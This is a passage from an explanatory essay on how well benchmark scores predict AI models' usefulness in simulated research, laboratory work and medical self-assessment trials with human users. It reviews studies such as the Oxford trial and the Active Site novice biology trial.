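The five-step chemistry project described earlier could not succeed more often than its weakest step. Song and colleagues similarly reason that outstanding results on a project require competence in all its component scenarios, but their metal complex results contradict this.

The models' weakness on those questions did little harm because the project didn't depend on it. A simulator calculated the properties of every proposed complex, so the models only had to notice which ligands tended to help. A bad proposal also cost little. If each proposal has a chance s of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N proposals succeeds is

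1 − (1 − s)^N

If each proposal independently has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 100 is correct is 99.4%. A model that is wrong 95% of the time can therefore be very useful if there is a reliable way to check its proposals.

Planning a synthesis is closer to the original chain, because one invalid step makes the whole route invalid. The models could retry here too, but retrying helped much less. GPT-5 made 4,701 attempts, an average of 47 per target, and left 47 targets unsolved. Attempts at the same hard molecule are probably not independent, because they tend to fail for the same reasons.

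A weak step limits a project when the work cannot avoid it and nobody can easily check and repeat it. Whether this is the case depends on how the project is organised, which a suite's score for a task cannot show.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited because they used a single search strategy, an evolutionary one, and a single way of prompting. A different strategy might have rewarded different abilities. The results might also have changed if the models had been allowed to use chemistry software directly.

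The second limit is that programs scored most of the results. For example, a neural network estimated whether the crystals were stable, and a crystal it rates as stable may be impossible to make. The gene project and some of the protein tasks used measurements from past experiments, but nobody ran new experiments based on the models' output. SDE is therefore mostly evidence about whether scores on questions predict success in simulated research.

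Some developers have tested models in a real laboratory. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 use several rounds of experiments to improve a procedure for copying DNA. Laboratory results are a much better standard than a simulator, but a study of one model cannot show whether benchmark scores predict those results.

### Cheaper stand-ins for studies of real use

Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, uses a series of tests that come progressively closer to real research. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, describe its four parts as they stood in February 2025:

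- Multiple-choice questions quickly measure how much a model knows. Some come from a language model that read 885 review articles on astronomy, and others from staff scientists.
- Open-answer tests ask for explanations or working code. One has 80 research programming problems, and the best models of the time solved 7.7% of them in full, although they solved many of the separate steps.
- In laboratory-style studies, an expert takes a research problem through every stage, from the first question to the final report, with several models as assistants. The expert gives each model the same prompts and grades it against a human researcher.
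- In field-style studies, scientists bring their own problems, and the team analyses their conversations with the model.

One laboratory-style study used a recent computing paper on how to save a language model's state during training without slowing the training. The solution depends on noticing that the model's parameters stay the same during most of each training step. GPT-4o needed five prompts to notice this and OpenAI's o1-preview needed one, although o1-preview had special instructions for scientific work. The number of prompts is a useful measure of progress, but two researchers need five to six hours to analyse and compare the models on one set of tasks.

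The field-style study collected 180 conversations with o1-preview in a single day in November 2024. Of the researchers who took part, 59% said that such models noticeably or significantly improved their productivity, but only 21% found the solutions notably novel. These figures reflect the researchers' opinions, and the study had no comparison group. Another language model graded 125 of the conversations on 29 skills, and Cappello and colleagues caution that people still need to check those grades.

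The Argonne paper presents its four parts as complementary and does not test whether results on the parts that are easier to run predict results on the more demanding ones. Argonne is well placed to test this because it could run the same models through all four. Until someone does, a high multiple-choice score is only weak evidence that a model will do well when a scientist uses it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, regards human uplift studies as the best measure of a model's helpfulness. In these studies, one group attempts a task with a model, another has only the internet, and the difference in results is the model's contribution. The institute wanted a substitute because such studies are too slow to repeat for every new model. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes tests in which a model writes the complete instructions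 a person would need and another model grades them.

One task is to plan how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants through pollen. The rubric has levels from 0 to 10, and a plan reaches a level only if it also meets the requirements of every lower one. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail, while higher scores mean a greater chance of success. The grader marks each plan ten times, and the median is its score. A separate score gives partial credit, so two plans missing the same component can still score differently.

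The grader rated 86% of o1-preview's plans feasible, the most of any model. But when experts applied the same rubric to a small sample of the plans the grader had passed, they downgraded more than 70% of them, so the grader was too lenient. Many of the downgraded plans used a generic piece of carrier DNA, although the rubric required a named one.

A more accurate grader would solve only part of the problem. Pencharz and colleagues think their tasks are a helpful substitute for studies in which people submit a written plan or code, but say it is unclear whether the tasks predict how much a model helps in a laboratory, where much of the work is finding out why an experiment failed.

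### Trials with human users

Randomised trials can show how well a model's own performance carries over to the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford team's trial of medical self-assessment. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each received up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

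When the models worked alone from the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, mostly because users left out symptoms or the models misread them. Judging from these figures, users included at most about half of the correct suggestions in their final answers. The models also gave wrong suggestions alongside the right ones, and users were not much better than chance at telling them apart.

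The team also checked whether two common tests would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and compared the scores for each scenario and model with those of real users. The MedQA and user scores were largely unrelated, and in several cases the MedQA score was above 80% while the user score was below 20%. Some scenarios had as few as six matching questions, though, which makes their MedQA scores noisy and would hide part of any real link.

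The other test replaced the human participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores had no relationship with real users' scores across scenarios. A suite with simulated users is therefore not a safe substitute for a trial. All three models date from 2024. Today's models ask better questions, which might help users, but the same gap could remain.

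Some biology trials measure benchmark scores, and others measure performance in real research. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without expertise answered biology questions on a computer. Those with access to models got over 17% right, against about 5% for those with only the internet. On one virology test, the averages were 27.7% and 5.1%. The benefit was large, but it was measured with benchmark questions.

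In the laboratory, the benefit of using models was much less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks, including growing cells and assembling DNA. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The team chose those models for their scores on biology benchmarks. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

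| Trial and outcome | Model's own result | People with models | People without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford: naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% | Significantly higher than with models |
| Oxford: choosing the right action | 56.3% | Below 44.2% | About the same as with models |
| Active Site: completing the core tasks | o3 beat 94% of experts on a virology test | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The Active Site result is based on four successes in one group and five in the other, so it cannot rule out a useful effect. With completion rates this low, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely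 on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Experts and skilled forecasters also failed to predict the result. Before the trial, they expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to finish, overestimating both success rates and the difference between them.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between test scores and results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. But heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

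*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is a later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, done for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Hong and colleagues had also found that models often produced wrong sequences in the DNA task. High benchmark scores therefore overstated both what the models knew in this setting and how much they would help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, but only another trial could show whether novices would now do better.

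### Whether real research can be predicted at all

A sceptic could say that no score can predict "performance in research" because no single result counts as such. A test can predict school grades because students sit similar examinations every year, but research projects differ in their aims, equipment and people, and it can take years to learn whether an idea was good. The best model in SDE changed with the project, and the Oxford trial's results depended on how people talked to the models.

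New models come out while trials of older ones are still running or awaiting publication. Participants in the Active Site trial got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they worked with older models for most of the trial. The Oxford paper appeared about sixteen months after its data collection ended. Trials also need many participants. Comparing ten models would be enough to detect a strong correlation between benchmark scores and trial results, but with the roughly 75 people per group that Active Site planned for, it would take about 750 people for eight weeks.

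A partial solution is to predict narrower outcomes. "Success in chemistry" may be too vague, but whether a proposed structure matches the one later determined by X-ray crystallography is a clear result, and a laboratory can collect hundreds of such results in its normal work. Scores on a task of interpreting spectra might predict these matches quite well, even if the suite's total score does not predict any specific outcome.

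Defenders of suites can also make the more modest claim that suites are useful for ruling models out. A model that cannot tell a plausible reaction from an absurd one is unlikely to plan a good synthesis route, even though a high score on synthesis questions doesn't show that a model can plan one. The trials are consistent with this view, since they show strong models failing to help and provide no evidence that weak models do help. Ruling models out also requires only a minimum standard that any useful model has to meet, not a stable ranking.

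For the metal complexes, a materials scientist who used SDE's questions to screen models would have rejected all three models that found the best complex in every run. A poor grader can also lead scientists to reject good models. Pencharz and colleagues warn that their grader gives low scores to sound plans that use methods missing from the rubric.

A low score is a good reason to reject a model only if the work needs the tested ability and nothing else supplies it. GPT-5 scored 0.23 on SDE's NMR questions, so a chemist who would act on its proposed structures without checking them should not use it to interpret NMR spectra. The score is a much weaker reason to reject the model if the laboratory has software that calculates the spectrum of each proposed structure and compares it with the measured one, because this check can rule out most wrong proposals using little computing time.
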